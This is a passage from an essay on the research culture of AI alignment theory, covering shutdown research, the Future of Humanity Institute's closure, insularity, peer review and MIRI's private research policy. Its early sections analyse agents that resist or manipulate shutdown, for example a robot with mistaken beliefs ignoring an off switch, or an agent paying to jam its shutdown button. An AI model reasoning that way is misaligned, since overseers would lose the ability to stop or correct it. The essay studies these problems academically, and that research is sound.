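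Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the uncertainty also has to be of the right kind. He described scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of the reward, such as a programmer's mistake, remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Using the same numbers, suppose the action is harmful, but a bug makes the robot assign zero probability to harm. The robot is then certain that the action is worth 10. If it expects the person to decide wrongly one time in ten, it values waiting at 9, so it acts without waiting. Even if it saw the person rush to the switch, it would attribute this to human error and go ahead. The robot therefore has no incentive to allow shutdown in the kind of case where people would most want an off switch.

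In the off-switch game, shutdown depends on the programmers getting the robot's whole set of initial beliefs about the reward roughly right. Carey wanted it to depend on a weaker assumption, such as that they had implemented one small, verified module correctly. He conceded that simple ways of achieving this have their own difficulties.

The defenders have largely accepted the point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, acknowledges in one sentence that a system may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Critch was then a research scientist at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, according to CHAI's announcement of the report (2020). The acknowledgement implies that designers must specify the uncertainty well, but it doesn't answer Carey's question about what would keep people safe if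 they failed to.

A more recent paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), addresses a different way for the robot to misunderstand. Someone who wants tea has to go to the kitchen, while someone who wants a snack could equally well go to the kitchen or the pantry. If the robot at first thinks tea and a snack are equally likely, and then sees the person go to the kitchen, it should raise the probability of tea only to two thirds. Even a perfectly rational person cannot remove this doubt by behaving in the ordinary way. The paper proposes that the person choose actions that will teach the robot, and that the robot interpret them accordingly. But the analysis assumes that the person's true goal is among the possibilities the robot considers, so it does not answer Carey's objection.

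*The Off-Switch Game* may be an example of drift. The original problem was to make a capable AI system let people switch it off, but the paper's solution does not cover the case in which the designers have made a serious mistake about the system's beliefs. The paper presents its model as a simple one, and other researchers have since restored some of what it omitted. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human irrationality and any beliefs the robot may have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. That paper began at a MIRIx workshop, part of a series associated with MIRI, so the university and nonprofit communities were not working in isolation. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a shutdown problem that separates the system's decision to obey from whether it and any subagents shut down.

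This looks more like good simplification than drift, because each of these papers brings the model closer to the original question. A critic could reply that researchers dealt first with the omissions that gave them tractable mathematics, while Carey's problem still lacks a full answer. Drift would explain this, but so would Carey's problem being harder. Nothing in the papers indicates that anyone avoided it to please a referee.

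### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is an example of a university department hosting research that does not fit its usual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. It belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, although its research crossed many disciplines.

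The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. On its website, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which it said had frozen fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow at the institute, complained of "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in his final report, as quoted by the Oxford Times.

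All these complaints are about administration. The statement does not say that the faculty told researchers to drop a question, adopt a philosopher's methods or publish in particular journals. It lists showing that rigorous research on "big picture questions" was possible as one of the institute's achievements. If the faculty wanted narrower work, the institute's members seem to have resisted for most of nineteen years. The Decoder reported that the final report also criticised the institute, saying it might have survived if it had put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. The report adds that misunderstandings multiply when two communities reason and communicate very differently.

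The closure is therefore a poor example of drift, because drift requires people to keep working while their problem changes, and here the people lost their jobs. A department can still affect which problems survive by not renewing the contracts of people who work on unusual questions. Those who remain will mostly work on ordinary ones, even if nobody has changed their mind. Younger researchers may also decide that unusual questions are not safe to study.

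Even that conclusion is uncertain, because most of the story comes from the institute. Sandberg warned in his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it would be biased and incomplete, and Oxford has said little publicly about its reasons. The faculty may have objected to the research, to the way the institute was run, or to something else.

### Thornley and the shutdown problem

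Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown is the clearest example of alignment theory that entered an established discipline and kept addressing its original problem. Thornley, a philosopher, has also criticised some of the arguments about rational agents popular on the alignment forums. His paper *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* appeared in Philosophical Studies, a leading philosophy journal, in 2024.

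*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concisely states the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals effectively. Any two of these conditions are fairly easy to combine. For example, a machine that does nothing will never interfere with its button, but it would be useless.

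Thornley asked whether an agent with ordinary, well-behaved preferences could meet all three. Suppose an agent running a business expects to make £100 if nobody presses the button and £20 if somebody does. It has a reason to spend £1 on jamming the button. If the designers promise it £120 of credit for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself. The designers could try to make the two outcomes exactly equal, but a small change in the agent's prospects would make them unequal again.

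His first theorem makes this precise for a class of situations in which the agent can influence whether someone presses the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which sets out the result, assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. Under these and some further conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the prospect it expects without the press to the one it expects with it, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

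The theorem is compatible with an agent that has no preference between the two prospects, provided the agent is not exactly indifferent between them. A person might have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, yet an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would not settle the matter, as it would if she were exactly indifferent. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. Such an agent could still prefer a larger profit to a smaller one over the same period, and would have no reason to pay for a longer period. He and several co-authors have since studied how to train simple agents to behave this way.

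Thornley narrowed the problem somewhat. He deals mainly with shutdown, while corrigibility, as defined in a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues, also covers an agent's willingness to let people modify its preferences. But he kept the feature that makes the problem hard, which is that a capable agent has goals that give it a reason to interfere with the button. The standard rules for adversarial examples, by contrast, removed the attacker's freedom to choose another method.

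It probably helped that the problem suited the discipline. Decision theorists already study what follows from assumptions about rational preference, and most of them had not seen that those assumptions conflict with a working off switch. Thornley could offer referees a theorem on the original question without having to replace it with a tidier question. Philosophy journals also publish papers that pose a problem clearly without fully solving it. Such papers are harder to publish at a conference that expects better benchmark scores.

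He also had a fixed target, the shutdown problem. Alignment researchers had described it years earlier, so a reader could check his conditions against theirs. His later papers moved towards training methods, and one went to a conference on technical AI safety, so he did not need philosophers' approval for every step. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a test of how AI systems respond to shutdown, cites three of his papers.

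This shows that people can do relevant theory in a philosophy department, but other problems may fit there less well. For instance, there is no obvious journal whose referees already care how concepts form in neural networks. Publication also doesn't settle how much Thornley's result matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under his conditions, but asks whether this supports a much stronger thesis, which it calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty. The answer depends partly on whether future AI systems will satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which the theorem cannot establish.

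## The charge that nonprofits become echo chambers with a private vocabulary

A community is insular if competent people outside it do not correct its mistakes. One cause is that members talk mainly to each other and never hear outside objections. Another is a private vocabulary, which leaves few outsiders able to object. A third is that nobody outside has to approve a result before it is published. A community can have one of these without the others. Topologists, for example, use words that hardly anyone else understands, but strangers still referee their proofs.

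Critics who call the alignment nonprofits an echo chamber mostly mean that their researchers talk among themselves and use a private vocabulary. For example, a reader commenting on Transformer's article about AI safety's insularity complained of an echo chamber "where researchers speak primarily to each other".

### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), would call that an epistemic bubble, a social network that leaves out relevant outside views. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from professors of aesthetics. These intelligent, reliable people would report every development in opera and ballet, but might never mention that the country was sliding into fascism. People often build such networks by accident, because they choose friends for company and then rely on them for information.

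In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen's definition requires a large gap in trust between members and non-members, which the group creates by discrediting outsiders and talking up its own members. To belong, a person must also accept certain core beliefs, including those that justify the gap. In every plausible real example he has met, members also take outsiders' disagreement as support for their beliefs. If a cult leader predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult, followers trust the leader more each time one does.

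Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble who meets a good objection has no particular reason to dismiss it, so visiting academics and trips to conferences should help. In an echo chamber, the same contact could make things worse.

Nguyen's complaint about echo chambers is that their members discredit outsiders just for being outsiders. Distrust alone does not make a group an echo chamber, because nobody can check most expert claims alone, so everyone has to trust some groups and distrust others. For example, a theorist might save time by no longer reading a critic who has misunderstood the problem three times.

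### How a shared mission could protect a shared mistake

The argument that nonprofits become insular starts with hiring. An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe hires people who think one is possible and who find its approach promising. Its grants come from donors with similar views, and its staff find their friends and their next jobs in the same circle, so voicing an unpopular opinion can hurt their careers and friendships. Those who come to doubt the approach either leave or find that colleagues take them less seriously. The remaining staff treat their agreement as a sign that they are right, and nobody is left to point out any mistaken belief they all arrived with.

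Nguyen illustrates the hiring problem with the example of a diet. If someone who believes the Paleo diet is best chooses trusted advisers because they believe it too, their unanimous support is very little evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached that view independently.

An invented example shows how much selection matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and competent people who study it accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten people picked at random all accepted the claim, the odds would rise from 1:1 to about 58:1. But an organisation that looks for ten people who accept the claim will find them whether or not it is true, so their agreement leaves the odds at 1:1.

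Nguyen applies this discount only to the beliefs a group used to select its members and whatever those beliefs entail. A nonprofit that hires people who are worried about AI has not selected them for their opinion of a particular lemma, so if they all check the lemma and find it correct, their agreement is still evidence. But if it hires people who already find agent foundations promising, their shared view that the programme is relevant is weak evidence. Selection by mission should therefore harm a nonprofit's judgement of relevance more than its judgement of technical quality.

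### Funders, employers and friends

Funders and employers in alignment research overlap. Coefficient Giving funds individual researchers as well as nonprofits and universities. According to Transformer, a tight circle of like-minded donors also pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, such as MATS and ARENA. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, began as a project of ARC. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient, the funder Longview Philanthropy, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

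Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. The people she interviewed said colleagues generally handle these ties in good faith. She also acknowledged that academics marry each other so often that they have a name for a couple's difficulty in finding jobs at the same university, the "two-body problem".

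Hiring through acquaintances happens in alignment theory too. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for his agent foundations group, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider people he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Ordinary convenience of this sort produces a bubble. Newcomers also learn about the field through channels that the community runs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, lists career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions among the ways the community's ideas developed and spread.

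These facts support the premise that funders, friends and employers overlap, but they don't show that anyone has lost a grant for disagreeing. Coefficient's $205 million figure doesn't separate theory from other work on advanced AI, and it doesn't show how much researchers depend on one donor without a total for the field.

Co-authorship is a more systematic measure of insularity, though the data here cover conference papers rather than nonprofits. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

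These three percentages are exactly consistent if one counts only authors who work purely on safety or purely on ethics. Those specialists seldom write with the other side, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so about half of the regular authors have some connection with both. Ethics researchers, whom nobody accuses of being a nonprofit subculture, collaborate among themselves almost as much as safety researchers do.

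### What insiders told an interviewer

In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), 17 AI safety experts discussed the field's prospects and whether its community had made any big mistakes. Eight thought the community was too insular, but they meant different things. Two said it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, two wanted more contact with academia, two thought people trained in computer science and mathematics undervalued other disciplines, and two objected to jargon. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept out people they considered stupid.

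Richard Ngo said that, in giving out jobs and grants, the field favours people who are concerned about AI risk. Four participants thought that many people in the field don't think for themselves enough, and Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of leading thinkers.

McLean had asked for mistakes, so people predictably named some. Eight is a minimum, because he did not ask everyone about insularity directly. He chose participants partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, and partly because he could reach them. Several participants criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. Under *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, his post introducing the interviews, a commenter objected that most of the 17 worked at AI companies or were close to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. Another reader noticed that some participants wanted the field to be less theoretical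 and less insular, while others wanted it to be more independent of AI companies, and guessed that each group was complaining about the other.

The interviews and Transformer's article are also not fully independent of each other. Adam Gleave and David Krueger appear in both. Gleave founded FAR.AI, which paid for the interviews, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. By Nguyen's reasoning, their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent sources. Both describe AI safety as a whole, which is far larger than the few dozen people who work on theory. They are good evidence that well-informed insiders worry about insularity, but weak evidence about how much it has damaged alignment theory.

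### Which condition the evidence fits

Most of this evidence fits a bubble rather than an echo chamber. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. In giving this answer, they expressed no distrust of anyone. A reader of McLean's interviews admitted they hadn't really understood how research worked until they attended ICML, the machine learning conference, and now thought that much of what people do to get published improves their science. One conference would not have changed the mind of a committed member of an echo chamber.

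The field also shows signs of distrust. After John Wentworth wrote a postmortem of alignment research, an organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, complained that parts of the rationalist community were becoming more dismissive of mainstream research as their own influence shrank. Another participant replied that certain objections were fatal to most current approaches, and that tens or hundreds of newcomers had heard them explained and still failed to deal with them. The participant answered "I don't believe you" when the organiser said that people in the criticised fields understood the problem very well.

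The participant treated a person's choice of research as a sign that they had not understood the objections, which an outsider could easily see as evidence of an echo chamber. But the participant was also relying on conversations with many of these researchers, who work in the alignment field themselves. The judgment is harsh and may be wrong, but it isn't distrust of people simply for being outsiders.

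Some of the distrust also began with academics. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had written off alignment as "very fringe". A theorist who remembers this has some reason to expect that a computer science professor won't take the work seriously. This becomes a problem if the theorist then dismisses a sound objection from a professor who has read the work.

Defenders of the nonprofits can answer this charge by pointing out that people who share a mission still disagree sharply. One forum commenter observed that most people doing research in MIRI's style think most of the others are going about it all wrong. Another agreed, and compared the discussion to crabs in a bucket, because the forum rewarded attacks on other people's frameworks more than attempts to build a useful one. But disagreement within a group can only correct mistakes that some of its members don't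 share. Two theorists could argue for years about how to formalise an agent without either asking whether the dangerous systems will resemble that sort of agent.

Nguyen thinks that people probably set up most echo chambers deliberately, or at least maintain them, to keep power. Nothing in the interviews or the article supports that. In earlier work, though, he described a kind that well-meaning people can create for themselves in areas where no test can show whether a supposed expert really is one. He offered morality and aesthetics as possible examples. Judging which theory would keep a future superhuman system safe has some of the same difficulty, because nobody can yet check the answer. A theorist who trusts only people with similar views on that question could drift into an echo chamber without anyone intending it.

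Researchers could test directly for an echo chamber by giving members the same objection, telling some that it came from an insider and others that it came from an outsider, and comparing their reactions. Neither the interviews nor the article measures trust this way.

### How private the vocabulary is

A private vocabulary can help create an echo chamber or a bubble. Nguyen cites a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who exaggerated the distance between his followers and everyone else by inventing jargon and changing the meanings of familiar words. In a bubble, jargon simply makes competent people give up reading.

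Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew terms from alignment and ordinary machine learning. About two thirds of them were academics. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Rough meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI pursue what people intend | 33% | 30% |
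| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading AI systems to the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
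| Markov random fields | Probability models that use a network of linked variables | 41% | 44% |

These experts were clearly less familiar with the alignment terms. But more than two in five were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in their own subject, so some of the gap is normal specialisation. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, who knew some of the machine learning terms less well than the other experts did. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. He claims in his abstract that just 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, although the table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

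### Why people might coin too many terms

In September 2022, Krueger, then at Cambridge, published a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, his earlier post on why he chose academia over industry. He argued that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lacked machine learning's established standards of rigour. He had heard that, as a result, trends, personality and celebrity had too much influence on which research people valued.

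A commenter developed this into an argument about incentives. The field was growing quickly, and people could gain a lot of status by publishing fast and claiming large contributions. When nobody can measure progress, the easiest ways to do this are to announce a new research direction, invent an attractive term, or use impressive mathematics that yields no useful result. Someone who coins a popular term gets credit whenever others use it, which is much more credit than someone gets for showing that an existing term was good enough.

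The same commenter offered a reason for doubt, which was that most people in the community believe they are working on the world's most important problem and would not publish something just to advance their careers if it drew attention away from better work. That may be true of their motives, but sincere people can still overrate a phrase that everyone is repeating. The commenter expected the forums to reproduce failures that critics had already found in mainstream machine learning, where academic standards had evidently not prevented them.

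### Three kinds of new term

Some new terms name new ideas. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The human version is familiar, since people with almost any goal can use money, but the prediction about AI systems needed a name. A sceptic can replace the term with its definition and argue about whether the prediction is true.

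Other terms rename ideas that people elsewhere already study. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim at, closely resembles an older idea in moral philosophy, that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. Yudkowsky added the steps of combining the wishes of all humanity and making the result a machine's goal. But a reader who knows only his term may never find the philosophers' objections, for instance that your fully informed self might have too little in common with you to judge what suits you. Researchers in natural language processing made a similar complaint to the publication Transformer about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. They said the newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

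The third kind of term has no stable meaning, and it does the most damage to theory. In the discussion under his 2022 post, Krueger gave "optimisation" as an example. People argue about whether an AI system contains an optimiser, but without a formal definition or a detailed experiment to refer to, they may be arguing about different things. Another commenter listed "optimizer", "agent", "utility" and "goal" among the most confusing words in debates about AI risk, and noticed that many of the words concern agency. The purpose of agent foundations is to make these concepts precise. The forum post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* compares the programme with work that starts from a metaphor instead of an axiom.

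Even the term "AI alignment" has no settled meaning. When one forum user ran Twitter polls on it, the answers split about evenly between two definitions. One covers only how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, and the other also covers which goal to choose. The user feared that the ambiguity would draw people to the first problem, where they can quickly improve a metric and publish a paper. If so, the ambiguous term could cause the kind of drift that critics blame on universities.

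Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, criticised this habit in *Danger of suggestive terminology*. He quotes a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who label part of a program "understand" or "goal" and then credit it with understanding or goals. McDermott was criticising academic AI research, long before the alignment nonprofits existed.

Defenders reply that a new subject needs new words, and that people often quarrel because they have too few of them. One forum user defended "x-risk", short for existential risk, by saying that the concept is useful and nobody has found a less strange name for it. A participant in the discussion with Krueger suggested, as a compromise, that a highly novel idea can start out loosely defined because its author is asking others whether it is promising. Once there is a large literature and people are talking past each other,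 somebody needs to define the terms formally or run an experiment. By that standard, new vocabulary is a bad sign mainly when it stays vague after years of use.

### Looking where no discipline looks

The nonprofits' best defence is that they were founded to have some separation from the disciplines. If university departments had found alignment theory worthwhile, there would have been little need for MIRI. Someone with an unfashionable idea needs colleagues who will accept its assumptions long enough to work out the consequences. Biologists, too, would get less done if they had to defend evolution at the start of every meeting.

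This defence has become more relevant to theory as the rest of the field has grown. A participant in the debate after Wentworth's postmortem argued that experimental work is now far less neglected than foundational work, so an additional researcher adds more by working on theory. If experimenters dominate the field, theorists may also find it harder to attract talent and money, or to sustain a coherent discussion. People who raise this worry are responding to real pressure to conform, from a larger group that doesn't share their assumptions.

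However, separation protects bad ideas as well as good ones, and the people inside have trouble telling which they have. Another researcher in that debate, who also disagreed with much of the mainstream approach, warned against settling into the role of an outsider who talks about interesting things but makes no real progress. He thought that people who reject the mainstream have to demonstrate their alternative in a concrete model or experiment, both to convince others and because it is easy to fool oneself with a beautiful idea. A nonprofit can do this while choosing its own problem, but it needs to state its results in terms that a competent stranger can follow and find one willing to read them.

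## Results published without outside review

In most academic subjects, a journal editor finds outside referees to review a paper before it is published. Alignment theorists can skip this review by posting on a forum or by keeping a result inside their organisation. How much they lose depends on what referees would have caught that colleagues and commenters miss.

### What reviewers are supposed to check

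Referees check whether a result is correct, whether it is new, whether the paper describes earlier work fairly, and whether the result matters enough to deserve other people's time. A referee for *Logical Induction* would check the proof that the algorithm meets the criterion, search the literature on probability and prediction for earlier versions of the idea, and see whether the paper credits them. She would then judge how much it matters that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements. For a logic journal, she would consider the result's importance to logic, which may have little to do with its relevance to alignment.

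Other ways of checking a result do only part of this work.

| Check | Correctness | Novelty and earlier work | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Sometimes, if a competent reader takes an interest | Only if a reader happens to know the literature | Often, but from readers who mostly share the author's aims |
| Internal review | Can be thorough, since colleagues know the argument | Limited to what colleagues have read | Weak, if the organisation hired people who already believed in the programme |
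| Conference review | Uneven, because reviewers are rushed | Usually, within machine learning | By the standards of machine learning |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, for the exact statement in the file | No | No |

The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for theoretical work, find fault with every existing venue. They think traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research, while conferences rely only on reviewers who are rushed and weakly motivated. Forums are extremely fast, and a few posts get deep scrutiny, but most get no expert review unless they are very popular. The organisers have a journal to promote, but people who disagree about whether to publish at all make many of the same complaints.

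### The dispute over "Publish or perish"

Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) retells, in stylised form, several conversations he had with safety researchers outside academia. He urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger asked about the people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and pointed out that progress in AI was making machine learning researchers take safety much more seriously. They agreed but said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested that they learn, or hire someone who could, they said that they had no time or energy for it and that nobody wanted to do it.

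Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read. He also offered a more cynical explanation. A researcher who doesn't publish is protected from competition, because newcomers must come to them for guidance and more skilled researchers are unlikely to make their work obsolete. Krueger said he was accusing no one of bad motives, only describing what the incentives favour. One commenter thought it much more likely that people exaggerate the downsides of academic writing because it is boring and frustrating. Another didn't see how this limited competition, since anyone can read a forum post for free and many journals charge for access.

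The most detailed objection came from a full-time alignment researcher who works partly on neuroscience. He had submitted no alignment papers for peer review in two years and had no immediate plans to. He distinguished between working things out, explaining them to people who already worry about AI, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He thought that, for some projects, getting a result into a conference would cut the time left for the first two by half or more. The loss would be greater if the prospect of publication changed what people worked on, which is the charge of disciplinary drift. He expected academics such as Krueger and the researchers at CHAI to keep explaining alignment to their colleagues anyway, so good ideas would spread through them.

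He also kept in contact with outsiders. He wrote posts for neuroscientists in familiar terms, emailed them for comments before publication, and asked them about their papers. Some told him he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to have read their paper closely. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal articles.

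His opponents accepted that this worked for him but thought he was unusually proactive. One of them, who writes for both forums and journals, also argued that he was doing the wrong calculation, because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, and researchers who weigh only what they personally gain and lose will publish too little. The researcher could reply that his estimate of lost research time was already about the field's interests. The same opponent said researchers can easily mistake work for progress when referees would quickly have found it incomplete or already done. People who have never written a peer-reviewed paper will also struggle to judge whether it is worth the trouble.

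Another commenter had shown forum articles to people who work in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little mathematics or code to judge whether the argument was right. This is one person's report, but if it is typical, these articles had no chance of outside correction. An author can email an expert and get no reply, and later readers won't know whether any expert looked at the work.

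Several people on both sides recommended preprints as a compromise. A preprint is easier for academics to find and cite than a forum post, and the author needs approval only from the server's moderators. Preparing one can still take a lot of work. One commenter helped turn two pieces of alignment research into preprints, and both needed substantial rewriting and expansion. The process makes an author state the claim clearly, but it doesn't guarantee that a competent person will check it.

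### Whether comments and votes can replace referees

Votes on a post are a poor substitute for a referee's report because they don't separate the questions a referee has to answer. Fifty people may approve of a post because the topic is important, even if none of them has checked the proof. The voters don't have to be experts, and they have usually seen how others voted.

Comments are better, since a commenter can name the step that fails but can't stop publication. If the author and a critic are still arguing after six replies, the post stays up, and few later readers will follow the argument to the end. Other people may then build on the claim because everyone seems to find it plausible. A referee with the same objection can make the author answer it, although the editor may side with the author.

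Defenders of the forums answer that journals review work badly. A commenter who had left neuroscience to publish on LessWrong called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Forum readers discuss a post in public, while journal reviewers discuss a paper in private and throw most of their analysis away. Another commenter complained of pressure to stick to tiny, clearly solvable problems and of referees who demand citations of their own unrelated work. Even a machine learning researcher who strongly endorsed Krueger's post called conference reviewing "atrocious" and advised people to put their papers online instead.

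These complaints are mostly compatible with the case against votes. Referees may be slow and careless, and a popular post may still have had no competent reader. Authors can post a result at once and submit it for review afterwards, but a theorist who has already convinced their funders and employers has little reason to submit it.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI withdrew even from informal outside checking. Under what MIRI (2018) called a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described this as the most extreme response yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

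Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for preferring to delay publication. One was that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes upper and lower limits for a number instead of a single approximate value, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory turned out to be central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

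He also thought that researchers who expected to publish were censoring themselves. Some avoided whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. When MIRI held closed retreats, researchers reported that they could think more freely.

The last main reason was the time it would take to explain the ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought that MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that explaining them would take a lot of effort and help few people. He had often met readers of MIRI's papers who deeply misunderstood their purpose. He also knew of no AI venue that would welcome a paper whose main achievement was to make its authors a little less confused.

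MIRI expected keeping its research private to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and judging candidates would be harder, and others working on the same problems would learn less from MIRI. Visitors and researchers elsewhere would also give less useful scientific feedback, because they would see less of the work. MIRI planned to offset the difficulties with recruiting, but expected to feel the full loss of feedback. Academics had reviewed some of its earlier papers at a funder's request, but they could not do the same for research that stayed private.

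The policy evidently did not cut off MIRI's money, though another expected drawback was that donors would hesitate to fund work they couldn't see. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI held no winter fundraiser. Some donors may have had private information about the research, but MIRI was still under little financial pressure to open its work to outsiders.

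In the same update, Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It aimed to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

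Outside reviewers might have helped answer that question, particularly if the fault was in the theory. But the project's failure is not good evidence against the policy. Ambitious research usually fails, and reviewers who shared none of MIRI's assumptions might have rejected the project in 2018 for bad reasons. MIRI also reached its negative verdict without outside reviewers, after about four years. The policy may have delayed that verdict, or hastened it by letting people work faster. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences of keeping research private. It has produced little data, because the update contains no technical account of the failed project that outsiders could examine.

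MIRI published some of its research, including two frameworks in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* that year. But MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so nobody could judge the private work from it.

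### A journal for alignment theory

The Alignment Journal is meant to provide the formal review that forums lack, without the delays of an ordinary journal. In early September 2026, it was taking submissions by invitation only, but its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, planned to open it to everyone in October.

A submission has to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems and impossibility results qualify, as do conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors would like more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They will normally desk-reject new benchmarks, essays that only propose a research agenda, and attacks or defences that don't engage with theory. Much of the work on small image perturbations would fail this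 test.

Accepted papers must be correct and advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems. They must also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The editors do not require strict novelty, so a paper that explains or combines existing results can be accepted. Reviewers therefore have to consider whether a result is useful to alignment researchers, a question that a referee for a logic journal could ignore.

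The eight senior editors come from both universities and independent organisations. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*; Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford; and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. Kosoy is also a senior editor, as is Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left the University of Melbourne and now leads research at Timaeus, an alignment organisation. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer and Jacob Tsimerman, an OpenAI researcher and Toronto professor who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

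#### Paying and naming reviewers

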